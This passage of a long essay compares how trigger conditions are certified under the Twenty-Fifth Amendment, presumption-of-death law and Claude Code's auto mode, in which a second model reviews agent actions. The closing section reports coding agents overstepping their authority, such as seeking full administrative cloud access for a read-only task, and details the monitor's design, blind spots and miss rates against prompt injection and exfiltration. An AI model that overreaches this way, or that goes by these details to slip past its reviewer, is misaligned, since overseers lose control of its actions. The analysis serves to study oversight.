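Under section 3, the president declares in writing that they are unable to do the job, and the vice president becomes acting president until the president declares the opposite. No one else has to agree. Gustafson explains that the drafters worried much more about presidents clinging to power than about presidents giving it up too readily, so they made the transfer easy and promised an easy return. A president loses power by declaring inability, which removes the usual objection to self-certification and may matter for AI agents too.

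Three presidents have used section 3, each time for a medical procedure under anaesthesia:

- Ronald Reagan, in July 1985, for the removal of a large polyp from his colon. He took his powers back about eight hours after the operation.
- George W. Bush, in 2002 and 2007, for colonoscopies. Each transfer lasted about two hours.
- Joe Biden, on 19 November 2021, also for a colonoscopy.

A president who declares that the inability is over certifies an expansion of their own power, and may do so an hour after waking from an anaesthetic. The Miller Center commission recommended almost automatic use of section 3 for up to 48 hours after a general anaesthetic, although Gustafson points out that some newer drugs wear off sooner. A vice president who thinks the president has returned too early can only ask the cabinet to join in invoking section 4.

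Reagan's letter in 1985 followed the procedure but denied that the drafters had meant section 3 for such a short operation. Gustafson attributes this denial to the belief that "unable" means the same thing in both sections. If it did, a president who claimed to be unable during a colonoscopy would give a future vice president a precedent for taking power on similar grounds. Gustafson proposes that presidents may use section 3 for any reason, while others may use section 4 only when the president cannot make or communicate a rational decision to step aside.

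The proposal addresses a real problem with incentives, since people will avoid admitting a weakness if others can use the admission to take their power. But its test for section 4 seems too narrow. A president with dementia might be able to sensibly discuss stepping aside, refuse, and still be unable to follow a fast-moving military crisis.

Feerick raises the possibility that a president could sign a section 3 declaration in advance, listing ailments that would trigger an automatic transfer of power. This would work like a springing power of attorney. He asks who would decide that a listed ailment had occurred, and what would happen if the president denied it. Section 3 does not specify either.

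### The unsigned papers of 1981

On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel. About a month earlier, the Justice Department had asked a young lawyer, Cass Sunstein, to study the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, apparently as background for an unlikely emergency. In *The 25th Amendment*, Sunstein recalls typing two declarations himself because the matter was too secret for a secretary. One was for Reagan to sign if he was able, and the other was for Vice President George H. W. Bush and the cabinet. A messenger took them to the White House.

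At 4:30 p.m. on March 30, 1981, surgeons were removing a bullet from President Reagan's lung and Vice President Bush was in the air. *Ignoring Section 4* (Safire, 1983) describes the president's counsel, Fred Fielding, laying out the papers for transferring power to Bush under section 4 before Secretary of State Alexander Haig and Bush's chief of staff in the White House Situation Room. Haig had told reporters that he was "in control" until Bush returned. He had also wrongly said that the Constitution placed the secretary of state next in line after the vice president; the Speaker of the House is next.

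Nobody signed either declaration. Reagan's aides at the hospital decided against a transfer of power, although the amendment gives aides no part in the decision. According to DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site, Reagan recovered quickly and indicated that he could work while he healed.

During the surgery, at least, the trigger condition almost certainly held, because a president under anaesthetic could not have responded to Bayh's missile scenario. This was therefore a failure to activate, even though no crisis occurred to make it harmful. Lack of preparation, the usual explanation for such failures, only partly explains this one. *An Eyewitness Account of Executive “Inability”* (Fielding, 2011) reports that the legal papers were ready within hours and that Fielding had begun a binder of contingency plans at the start of the administration. But no certifier was both available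 and willing to sign. Reagan was conscious when he entered the hospital and could have used section 3 before the operation, but once he was under anaesthetic, only Bush and the cabinet could act.

### Calls to use section 4 since 2021

No vice president has invoked section 4. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, some cabinet members discussed invoking it, and Education Secretary Betsy DeVos reportedly supported the idea. The House passed a resolution urging Vice President Mike Pence to act. He refused, writing that the amendment was for incapacity or disability and should not become "a means of punishment or usurpation". In 2024 some politicians called for invoking section 4 against Biden because of his age.

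Calls to invoke the amendment returned in April 2026 over Trump's statements about the war with Iran. Time (2026) reported that they came from Democratic members of Congress and from several Republicans and former Trump allies. The calls continued in November, when IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (2026) still described a transfer of power as possible only with the support of Vance and a cabinet majority. No declaration was made in 2025 or 2026.

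These cases are harder to call failures to activate than the one in 1981, because people disagree about the trigger condition itself. Just Security distinguishes three readings of inability: a diagnosed medical inability, one that officials infer from erratic conduct, and whatever the officials choose to call inability. The Yale clinic prefers the second, provided that the officials consult medical experts who know the president's condition. Pence's refusal was correct on his own, narrower reading. The vague wording lets officials respond to situations the drafters could not foresee, but a vice president who would rather not act can nearly always find a reading under which the president is still able.

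## Declaring a missing person dead

A missing person usually doesn't know that anyone is deciding whether they are dead, whereas a president who disagrees with a finding of inability can contest it the same day. Nobody can examine the missing person, and no doctor can certify a death without a body, so relatives have to ask a court to rule based on the person's absence.

Until a court declares a missing person dead, the law generally treats that person as alive. The Ministry of Justice's *Presumption of Death Act 2013* (2013), the official notes on the statute of that name, explains that in England and Wales a disappearance does not change who owns or controls the person's property. A wife may be unable to sell the house she owns with her missing husband or claim on his life insurance. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act lets a lawyer, judge or official certify that someone is missing, but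 that helps only if the missing person signed a power of attorney before disappearing.

Before the 2013 Act, an English family might need one procedure to end a missing person's marriage and another to deal with the estate, and some of these procedures did not lead to a death certificate. According to Solicitors Journal's *Omnipotence of the Presumption of Death Act 2013*, Rachel Elias took 13 years to register the death of her brother, Richey Edwards of the Manic Street Preachers. Families can now ask the High Court for a single declaration of death that applies for all purposes.

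### Seven years in England, five in Ohio

English common law presumed a person dead after seven years in which nobody had heard from them, although proof that they were alive defeated the presumption. Under the 2013 Act, which keeps the seven-year period, the High Court must make the declaration if it is satisfied that the missing person has died or that nobody has known them to be alive for at least seven years.

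Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 2121*, a person is presumed dead after five years of continuous absence from their last home if nobody has heard from them. The presumption arises sooner if the person faced "a specific peril of death" when the absence began. Suppose a fisherman's boat sinks in a storm on Lake Erie and searchers find only wreckage. His family can go to court without waiting five years, because the event that explains his absence probably also killed him. A man who drives away after an argument has faced no such peril, even if his family is worried. An English court can also act early, but only if it is satisfied that the person has died.

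The rules based on absence alone replace a fact that nobody can check, the person's death, with one that people can. An English judge using the seven-year ground has to find only that nobody has known the person to be alive during that time, which can be true of someone living quietly abroad. In that case the certificate is accurate and the trigger condition holds, so this is not a false activation in the strict sense. The harm to the living person comes from the legislature's choice of condition, and even a careful, independent certifier cannot prevent it.

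The date of death is also partly a convention. If an English court is satisfied that someone died between 1 January and 31 March but can't tell when, it must choose 31 March. If the only evidence is seven years' absence, it must choose the last day of the seven years. The Ministry of Justice gives an example in which Z was last known to be alive on 1 May 2008, so a court dates the death to 1 May 2015. Z's will leaves a property to B, or to C if B dies first. B dies two weeks after that date and so inherits. Evidence then emerges that Z was alive on 1 June 2008. This moves Z's official date of death to 1 June 2015, after B's death, so the property should have gone to C. Ohio avoids such calculations by dating the death to the day of the court's decree.

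### Who applies and who receives notice

In Ohio the applicant can be the state's attorney general, an heir, or anyone else who may gain property or a right from the death. In England and Wales a spouse, civil partner, parent, child or sibling can apply, and others must persuade the court that they have a sufficient interest. Most applicants will therefore gain something if the court agrees with them, but excluding them would leave few people with a reason to apply.

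Chapter 2121 does not specify how hard the applicant must have searched. It does require a notice in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks, and the hearing must come at least four weeks after the last notice. Even the fisherman's family would wait about seven weeks from the first notice. The missing person is formally a defendant, but the applicant need not serve them with a summons and the court need not appoint anyone to represent them. At the hearing, spouses and people with a financial interest may testify.

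The applicant must also name as defendants any known parties whose contractual obligations would change if the person were dead. In practice these include life insurers, which may be the only participants who would lose money if the finding were wrong, and so have a reason to look for the person. If the missing person had no life insurance, there may be nobody at the hearing with such a reason.

In England, too, the applicant must advertise the case, and the court must refuse to hear it if they don't. The court can send the papers to the Attorney General, who may intervene. It can also order third parties to provide information relevant to whether the missing person is alive, so a judge who doubts a family's account can seek evidence that the family did not choose.

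### Scott v. McNeal (1894)

Moses Scott disappeared from Thurston County, Washington Territory, in March 1881. On 2 April 1888 Mary Scott, to whom he owed money under a court judgment, asked the local probate court to appoint an administrator for his estate. The judge had a notice posted in three public places, heard witnesses and made the appointment on 20 April. The testimony suggested that someone had murdered Scott around the time he vanished, but the judge dated the death to about 25 March 1888, seven years after the disappearance.

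The administrator sold Scott's land at auction for $301.50 and used the money to pay off a mortgage. The buyer resold the land the next year for $800 to the McNeals, who made valuable improvements. Scott came back in July 1891 and sued for his land. Washington's courts sided with the McNeals, who had bought in good faith.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Scott v. McNeal*, in an opinion by Justice Gray. Washington's statutes gave the probate court power over the estates of dead people, and Scott was alive, so that court never had power over his land. It could assume he was dead after seven years' absence, but his return disproved the assumption and made everything done under it void. The sale also violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to take a person's property without due process of law. The notice was for Scott's heirs and creditors, and Gray wrote that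 "all their interests are adverse to his", so notice to them was not notice to Scott.

Gray also rejected an 1875 New York decision that protected a savings bank after it paid a living depositor's money to an administrator. The court had reasoned that the probate judge had a duty to decide whether the depositor was dead. Four years later, in a case between the same parties, New York's judges ruled the other way because the probate judge had never considered the question. Gray observed that under these rulings the administrator's authority depended on whether the judge thought the man was dead, not on whether he was.

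Gray's rule protects owners well but makes the certificate nearly useless to outsiders. Even a buyer who reads the court's order carefully could lose the land if the missing person ever returns. Buyers would presumably pay less for such land, which harms the heirs in the much more common case where the person is dead.

### Cunnius v. Reading School District (1905)

The school district of Reading, Pennsylvania, had to pay Margaret Cunnius, later Margaret Smith, yearly interest on $569.61. She left Reading in 1888. Nobody there had heard from her by March 1897, when her only son applied to have her estate administered. The administrator collected the unpaid interest from the school district. Smith was living in Sacramento, California, and in 1899 she sued the district, arguing that it still owed her the money.

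This time the U.S. Supreme Court upheld what the state court had done in the owner's absence. Justice White distinguished a state's power over the estates of the dead from its power over the property of people who have been gone for an unreasonable time. Washington had used only the first power. Pennsylvania had passed a statute in 1885 specifically for absent people, and Smith had been gone for nearly nine years. The Pennsylvania court therefore had power over her property even though she was alive.

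The statute also had safeguards that Scott had lacked. After four weekly advertisements and a hearing, the court had to publish a second notice for two weeks and, where practicable, also publish it near the person's last known address outside the state. Anyone then had twelve weeks to show that the person was alive, so the whole process took at least four months. Before heirs could receive anything, they had to give security for repaying it with interest if the owner returned. If they could not, the money stayed invested and they received only the income. The court could revoke the administrator's authority at any time on proof of life.

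White accepted that a state would still violate the Fourteenth Amendment if it presumed death after an arbitrarily short absence, gave inadequate notice, or transferred the property without adequate safeguards for the owner.

The decisions are harder to reconcile than White suggested. In *Scott*, Gray had endorsed a lower court's statement that a state could not make a finding of death conclusive against an absent owner, even to protect people who "innocently deal" with the administrator, as the school district had. White replied that the general language in Gray's opinion had to be read in context, and Gray's statement did concern findings made without any notice to the owner. But an advertisement in a Reading newspaper was hardly more likely to reach Smith in Sacramento than a notice in Thurston County was to reach Scott.

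The safeguards are a more convincing distinction than the notice. Smith could not make the school district pay twice, but the statute preserved her claim against anyone who had received her money as an heir. The people who had gained from a mistake therefore bore the loss, rather than an outsider who had relied on the court.

### What a returning person can recover

Ohio's chapter divides the loss in much the same way. A court may vacate its decree within three years if it is satisfied that the person is alive. The executor's or administrator's powers then end, but everything they did before that day remains valid. The returning person gets back whatever is left in the estate and can recover the rest, or its value, from the people who received it.

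Suppose a man returns after two years to find that his daughter inherited his house and sold it for $200,000. The buyer keeps the house. The daughter owes her father its value, and a bond she had to give before selling covers the debt. She may deduct what she spent on looking after the property and reasonable support for his younger children. If she also received a life insurance payout, she must return the amount above the policy's cash value, with interest and without these deductions, because that money would not have existed without the mistake.

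Some consequences are permanent from the first day. The decree dissolves the person's marriage, and vacating the decree does not restore the marriage. England has the same rule, which keeps a spouse who has remarried from being married to two people. Buyers in England who paid in good faith also keep what they bought.

Jurisdictions differ on how long a missing person has to get a declaration of death reversed. In England and Wales a court can revoke the declaration at any time, but after five years it can make orders about property only in exceptional circumstances. Ohio's three-year limit applies to the decree itself, so a person who returns later may remain legally dead.

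### Donald Miller Jr.

Donald Miller Jr. left his home in Arcadia, Ohio, in 1986. His former wife, Robin Miller, said that he owed $26,000 in child support by 1994, when she asked the probate court in Hancock County to declare him dead. The decree allowed their two daughters to receive Social Security benefits. There were rumours that his parents had heard from him, but nobody testified to that.

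Miller said he had lost his job and was an alcoholic. He had drifted through Georgia and Florida before returning to Ohio around 2005, and his parents told him he had been declared dead. In 2013, aged 61, he asked the court to reverse the decree so that he could get a driver's licence and use his Social Security number again. Judge Allan Davis saw him in the courtroom and remarked that he appeared to be in good health. But the Star-Advertiser's *Ohio judge tells man he's still legally dead* reports that Davis told him, "you're still deceased as far as the law is concerned," because the three-year limit for reversing the decree had ended in 1997.

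Robin Miller opposed the request because she could not afford to repay the benefits. The three-year limit exists for people in her position. Ohio already protects buyers and new marriages without it, so its main effect is that after three years, heirs and other recipients can spend what they received without fear of having to return it. She had a strong case for that protection because she had raised two children without the support he owed, and his own silence had caused the mistake.

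Miller could not get a licence or work under his own Social Security number. His lawyer thought he might have a challenge against the Social Security Administration in federal court, but according to the ABA Journal's *Man who appeared in court is legally dead, judge says*, he couldn't afford to try. The time limit had expired about eight years before he says he learned of the decree. It would apply even to someone held hostage for those years, because the chapter has no exception for people who could not have known.

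Ohio could protect Robin Miller by letting a court recognise her former husband as alive from 2013 onwards but leave past payments alone, which is roughly what the English Act allows. A company should likewise separate ending an AI agent's emergency access from undoing the changes the agent has already made. The agent should lose write access as soon as the engineer calls back, however late that is. A time limit on undoing its changes may be sensible, because customers will have started relying on them.

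### Lal Bihari and the land clerk

Nobody appears to have lied about Miller's absence, but Lal Bihari, from the Azamgarh district of Uttar Pradesh in northern India, was never missing. He was weaving saris in Mubarakpur when an official in his father's village recorded that he had died on 30 July 1976. His share of the family's land, about a fifth of an acre, passed to relatives. Outlook India's *In UP's Azamgarh, 'Living Dead' Have A Long Legal Battle To Fight* says an aunt reported the death, while NDTV's *How A Farmer From UP Lived As A 'Dead Man'* says an uncle did.

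Lal Bihari learned that he had been recorded as dead when he needed documents for a bank loan. In Open's *The Living Dead*, he recalls telling the land clerk, or *lekhpal*, that he was standing in front of him and that they had met before. The clerk read Bihari the record of his death.

It took Lal Bihari 18 years to get the record corrected. To create official evidence that he was alive, he stood for election against Rajiv Gandhi, kidnapped a young cousin hoping the police would open a case, and applied for a widow's pension for his wife. Officials restored him to the records on 30 June 1994, but he then gave the land to his cousins. He later sought 250 million rupees in compensation. Lokmat Times (2023) reports that the Allahabad High Court dismissed the claim, ordered him to pay 10,000 rupees for wasting its time, and blamed the original wrong on his relatives' greed.

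The clerk who formally certified the death did not inherit the land, but his independence offered little protection if he relied on relatives who did. Lal Bihari says his relatives also paid bribes, but relatives can get a living person declared dead without bribery. A magistrate in Azamgarh told Outlook India that officials often can't contact someone who has moved away, so a relative can bring false witnesses. An engineering manager who opens a database to an AI agent after reading only the agent's account of an outage is in a similar position to the clerk.

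India's National Human Rights Commission recorded in 2007 that officials had corrected 335 such cases. Correcting one record may not be enough. When Dhiraji Devi returned in 1995 from working in another state, she found that her husband's family had had her declared dead ten years earlier and taken her share of the land. An official eventually restored her to the family register, but the land records did not change.

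### Living people in the US death record

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps a national record of deaths, which other agencies and outside organisations use to stop payments and detect fraud. Recording a death there is much quicker than getting a court decree. Reports come mainly from the states, but also from relatives, funeral homes and banks. 401(k) Specialist's *SSA Pushes Back on Claims of Widespread Death Record Fraud* quotes a 2008 audit that found the agency treated reports from relatives and funeral homes as already verified and posted them immediately.

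The latest official figures are in *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), by the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General. The administration recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found that 12,504 of those records, or 0.22 percent, were wrong, which is about 34 living people a day. In March 2025 it had put the number at fewer than 10,000 a year, according to CBS News.

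The percentage is low partly because the total was unusually high; the agency had previously described about three million reports a year. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) says the agency had added 17 million missing dates of death to its records since the start of the Trump administration, so many of the deaths it posted in 2025 may have occurred years earlier. The 12,504 also includes only the errors the agency knows about. People wrongly listed as dead have a strong reason to report the error, but a missing date of death can go unnoticed for decades because nobody loses a benefit.

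A bank may close the account of someone mistakenly declared dead, and employers and lenders may turn them away. WSOC-TV's *Woman loses benefits after Social Security mistakenly declares her dead* (2026) describes an Atlanta woman recovering from heart failure who lost her benefits and ran up tens of thousands of dollars in medical bills.

The inspector general's auditors also examined the cases of 175 people whose death records the agency had corrected between 2020 and 2024. In 78 cases, or 45 percent, staff had not properly documented why they had recorded or removed the death. The agency therefore can't tell how many errors began with a mistyped number and how many with a false report from a relative, which need different remedies. In two other cases, staff corrected the death record but did not update the payment records to restore benefits.

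### Guardianship after 90 days

A family whose relative vanished four months ago may need to pay the mortgage long before anyone can presume a death, and may still believe that the person is alive. Until recently, English law offered them little except an application for presumed death. Applying can feel like a betrayal, according to *A review to explore the low uptake of the Guardianship (Missing Persons)* (2025) by Missing People, a British charity that supports such families.

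The UK Parliament's *Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017* gives courts an interim power to appoint a guardian for some or all of a missing person's property once the person has been missing for 90 days. According to Missing People, 96 percent of missing people are found within 48 hours and fewer than 1 percent are gone for more than a month, so the wait excludes nearly everyone who is about to return. If a decision can't wait that long, the court can act sooner, but only for the property that the decision concerns.

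An order must end within four years, but the court can make another. The guardian is legally the missing person's agent and must act in their best interests, keep accounts and, if the court requires it, give security. The Public Guardian, the official who also oversees powers of attorney, supervises guardians, receives their reports and deals with complaints. A guardian can't make a will for the missing person and can't give away their property without the court's permission, except to support their dependants.

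The court must consider conflicts of interest when it chooses a guardian, but being a relative or standing to benefit from the appointment does not by itself count as a conflict. An interested person can therefore hold the power, but a judge decides whether the conditions for it exist. A guardian who has reasonable grounds to believe that the person is no longer missing must promptly ask the court to revoke the order. In this case the guardian does have a certifying role, but loses power by making the finding, as a president does when declaring their own inability.

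A guardian has less power than an heir, but what the guardian does can't always be undone, because the court can allow the guardian to sell the missing person's house. Louisiana's nineteenth-century code, which Gray described in *Scott*, was stricter. It let a court appoint a curator for an absent person's property and later put the likely heirs in provisional possession, but neither the curator nor the heirs could sell or mortgage the land. An owner who returned at any time recovered the property or its proceeds. The drawback of banning sales is that a family with no other assets might need to sell the house to pay the missing person's debts.

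Hardly anyone has used the English power. The charity Missing People had counted 13 successful applications by its August 2025 review. Court and other fees usually come to at least £500 to £1,000, a solicitor adds £2,000 or more, and one guardian paid between £9,000 and £10,000. Only seven people answered the charity's survey of families, and most of them had not heard of the Act. One guardian, whose missing daughter's only asset was money in the bank, objected to the complicated yearly report and its £160 fee. She planned to withdraw the money after four years, put it in a safe and give up the guardianship.

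Sarah Young, a solicitor who has worked with such families for more than ten years, told the charity that she had advised only one to seek guardianship. She recommends applying for presumed death much more often, and one family member in the review described that route as much cheaper and simpler. The incentives are backwards, because the temporary power costs more than the one that ends a marriage and distributes an estate. Families without evidence of a death must wait seven years to take the cheaper route, and may have no affordable power in the meantime. The charity wants the government to consider a more limited order, and a separate way to do things like cancel direct debits and pay urgent bills.

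## Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model approves actions

Few English families apply for guardianship, partly because its safeguards require so much money and effort. Safeguards also burdened users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands and edits files on their computers. By default, the agent asked permission before most of these steps. Many users stopped reading the requests or switched them off, so in March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead.

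### Approval fatigue

Users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3 percent of requests for individual actions. The comparison is imperfect because someone may reject a plan just to get a better one. Still, people seem to think harder about one large question than about each of many small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

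*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions ran on automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even a careful user could have approved it.

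A long record of approvals is weak evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. Experience also changes how people supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

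*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared commercial agents with academic proposals and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an AI reviewer, and that users might have little or no control over it.

### What the classifier reviews

Auto mode lets some actions through without review. The agent may read and search files, and it may edit most files in the project because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. The user's narrow rules, such as one that allows a particular test command, still apply. Auto mode suspends broader rules that would let the agent run any program, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the reviewer.

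The classifier, a separate Claude model, reviews nearly everything else, including web requests and most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, which keeps computing costs down.

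When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. If the classifier doesn't return a decision, Claude Code does not run the action.

The fallback works only if somebody is there to answer, so it would not help the company in the server example at three in the morning. In March, auto mode ended any unattended run that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working and only the blocked action does not run.

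### Why the classifier does not see the agent's reasons

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge what the agent did, "not what the agent said". Otherwise, an agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, and the classifier might approve the deletion for that reason.

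Anthropic also tested alternatives. The classifier did worse on a set of real overreaching actions when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. When it could read only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things users had plainly asked for. A reviewer needs the user's messages because they are the evidence of consent.

To protect the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file to redirect the agent, Claude Code removes the results of commands from its input. Those instructions cannot mislead a classifier that never reads them. A separate program scans web pages and files before the agent reads them.

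If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent names a particular one, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up, because it does not read tool results. For the same reason, it couldn't confirm an agent's report that a website was down. The land clerk in Azamgarh accepted whatever the interested relatives told him. Auto mode's classifier avoids being persuaded in this way by ignoring the agent's own account, but that leaves it unable to certify most facts about the world.

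An agent can also delegate part of its task to another agent. The first agent's instructions look to the helper like the user's own, so everything in them appears to have the user's consent. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handoff, when the classifier can still compare it with the user's request.

### Changes to the agent's own permissions

Auto mode approves individual actions and does not decide whether an agent should have wider powers in future. By default, it blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings. Anthropic classes such changes, along with switching off logs, as actions that make a system harder to monitor or defend. Wrongly approving a change to the permission settings could also exempt every later command from review.

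According to Anthropic, the classifier ignores auto mode rules stored in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions for the agent. By default, it also stops the agent from altering the record of its own session, which the classifier relies on as evidence.

Anthropic describes an internal incident in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

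The user can override most blocks, but only by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. That consent covers only the one action unless the user grants a standing permission, so any standing expansion of the agent's powers has to come from the user.

Auto mode also bars the agent from certifying that a user's condition has been met. If a user tells the agent to wait for a review before deploying new code, the classifier will block deployment until the user lifts the restriction in a later message. According to Anthropic's documentation, "Claude's own judgment that a condition was met does not lift it." If the engineer in the server example wrote "don't touch the database unless I fail to answer", the database would stay off limits even after the agent found that nobody had answered. The ban prevents one kind of false activation but guarantees a failure to activate when the engineer really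 is out of reach.

The ban exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a written rule that denies the action. Anthropic notes that the Claude Code program enforces such rules rather than the model, so unlike the safeguard at PocketOS, they don't depend on how the agent reads its instructions.

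### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions that Claude Code had taken for its employees in ordinary work. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them, or about 40. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised. It wrongly allowed 17 percent of these, or about nine. Of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, it missed 5.7 percent.

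On its own, the quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of overreaching ones. Adding the slower second stage cut wrongful blocks to about 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Anthropic evidently judged that people would stop using a reviewer that blocked one harmless action in twelve.

The 17 percent figure rests on a small sample, nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample may also be too easy, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

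### When something resembling consent is not enough

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to shared code. The agent might then try a force push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier would accept the request as permission, even though the user had said nothing about overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one.

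Joseph Goosley's authority to sell his mother's house was also inferred from earlier dealings, but the Pennsylvania judges had a full trial record to work from. The classifier must decide from a few messages, before the action runs. Anthropic had tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but had found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Clear instructions about what an agent may do help its reviewer, and they can also prevent some overreach before the reviewer has to catch it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested coding agents on harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised the share of Claude Code's runs that went beyond the task from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. Other agents showed similar increases.

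### People and the classifier compared

The classifier's misses matter less if the person it replaces would have missed more. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

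The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers also got worse, blocking about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The study counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The classifier wrongly blocked few actions in March, so it probably did not earn its score that way, but the March figures came from a different set of actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

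People can do much better than 13.6 percent when the questions are fewer and clearer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the task. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands.

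In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants blocked only 53.9 percent of them, slightly less than people who had no model. Any fallback to a person has this weakness, because the person can still approve actions that the reviewer was right to refer.

Yan's last group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved most of what the assistant asked about, and the group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreaching actions. A conditional grant requires the principal to decide something beforehand, but most of these participants put the decision off until the assistant asked, when they were less careful.

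### How independent the two reviewers were

If people and the classifier make different mistakes, a company could catch more of them by using both. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
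| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5 percent. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, matching their overall rate of 13.6 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, so the testers and the classifier seem to have shared some blind spots. Presumably some commands looked harmless to almost anyone. But if the testers saw only a few different commands, one deceptive example could account for much of the gap.

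Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore have helped little. The classifier alone let through 116 dangerous commands, and letting either reviewer block an action would have reduced that to 110. The overlap in their errors explains only part of this. The testers caught only one dangerous command in seven, so even if the errors had been unrelated, the two together would still have let through about 100. Adding the classifier to the testers, by contrast, would have cut the number from 910 to 110.

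A company choosing a certifier gains little from independence if the second certifier rarely notices anything. A fresh engineer who reads one plain-language question might have caught far more of the 116 than a tester on the sixtieth prompt. The study measured human review under the conditions where fatigue does the most damage, and many programmers work under those same conditions.

### The default since August

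According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. All users could turn it on by 10 July. On 7 August Anthropic published the tester study and announced that auto mode would become the default. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, although organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

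In its August announcement, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves rather than rely on auto mode. Those changes would include nearly anything the agent in the server example might do to the database.

### Limits of the company's own tests

Anthropic designed the study, sells the product, and was about to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a dangerous command could not have destroyed anything of theirs. Programmers might read prompts more carefully when their own work is at risk, or less carefully because they have deadlines and have seen thousands of prompts before.

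Anthropic took real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade them for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

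Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, so the two models may have learned the same mistaken ideas about which commands are safe. This risk is separate from any bias a model has when reviewing itself. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier does not remove errors the classifier would make without them.

Outside firms ran some of the tests, but at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, however, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who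 writes about the security of coding agents, welcomed the results but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Independent evaluations

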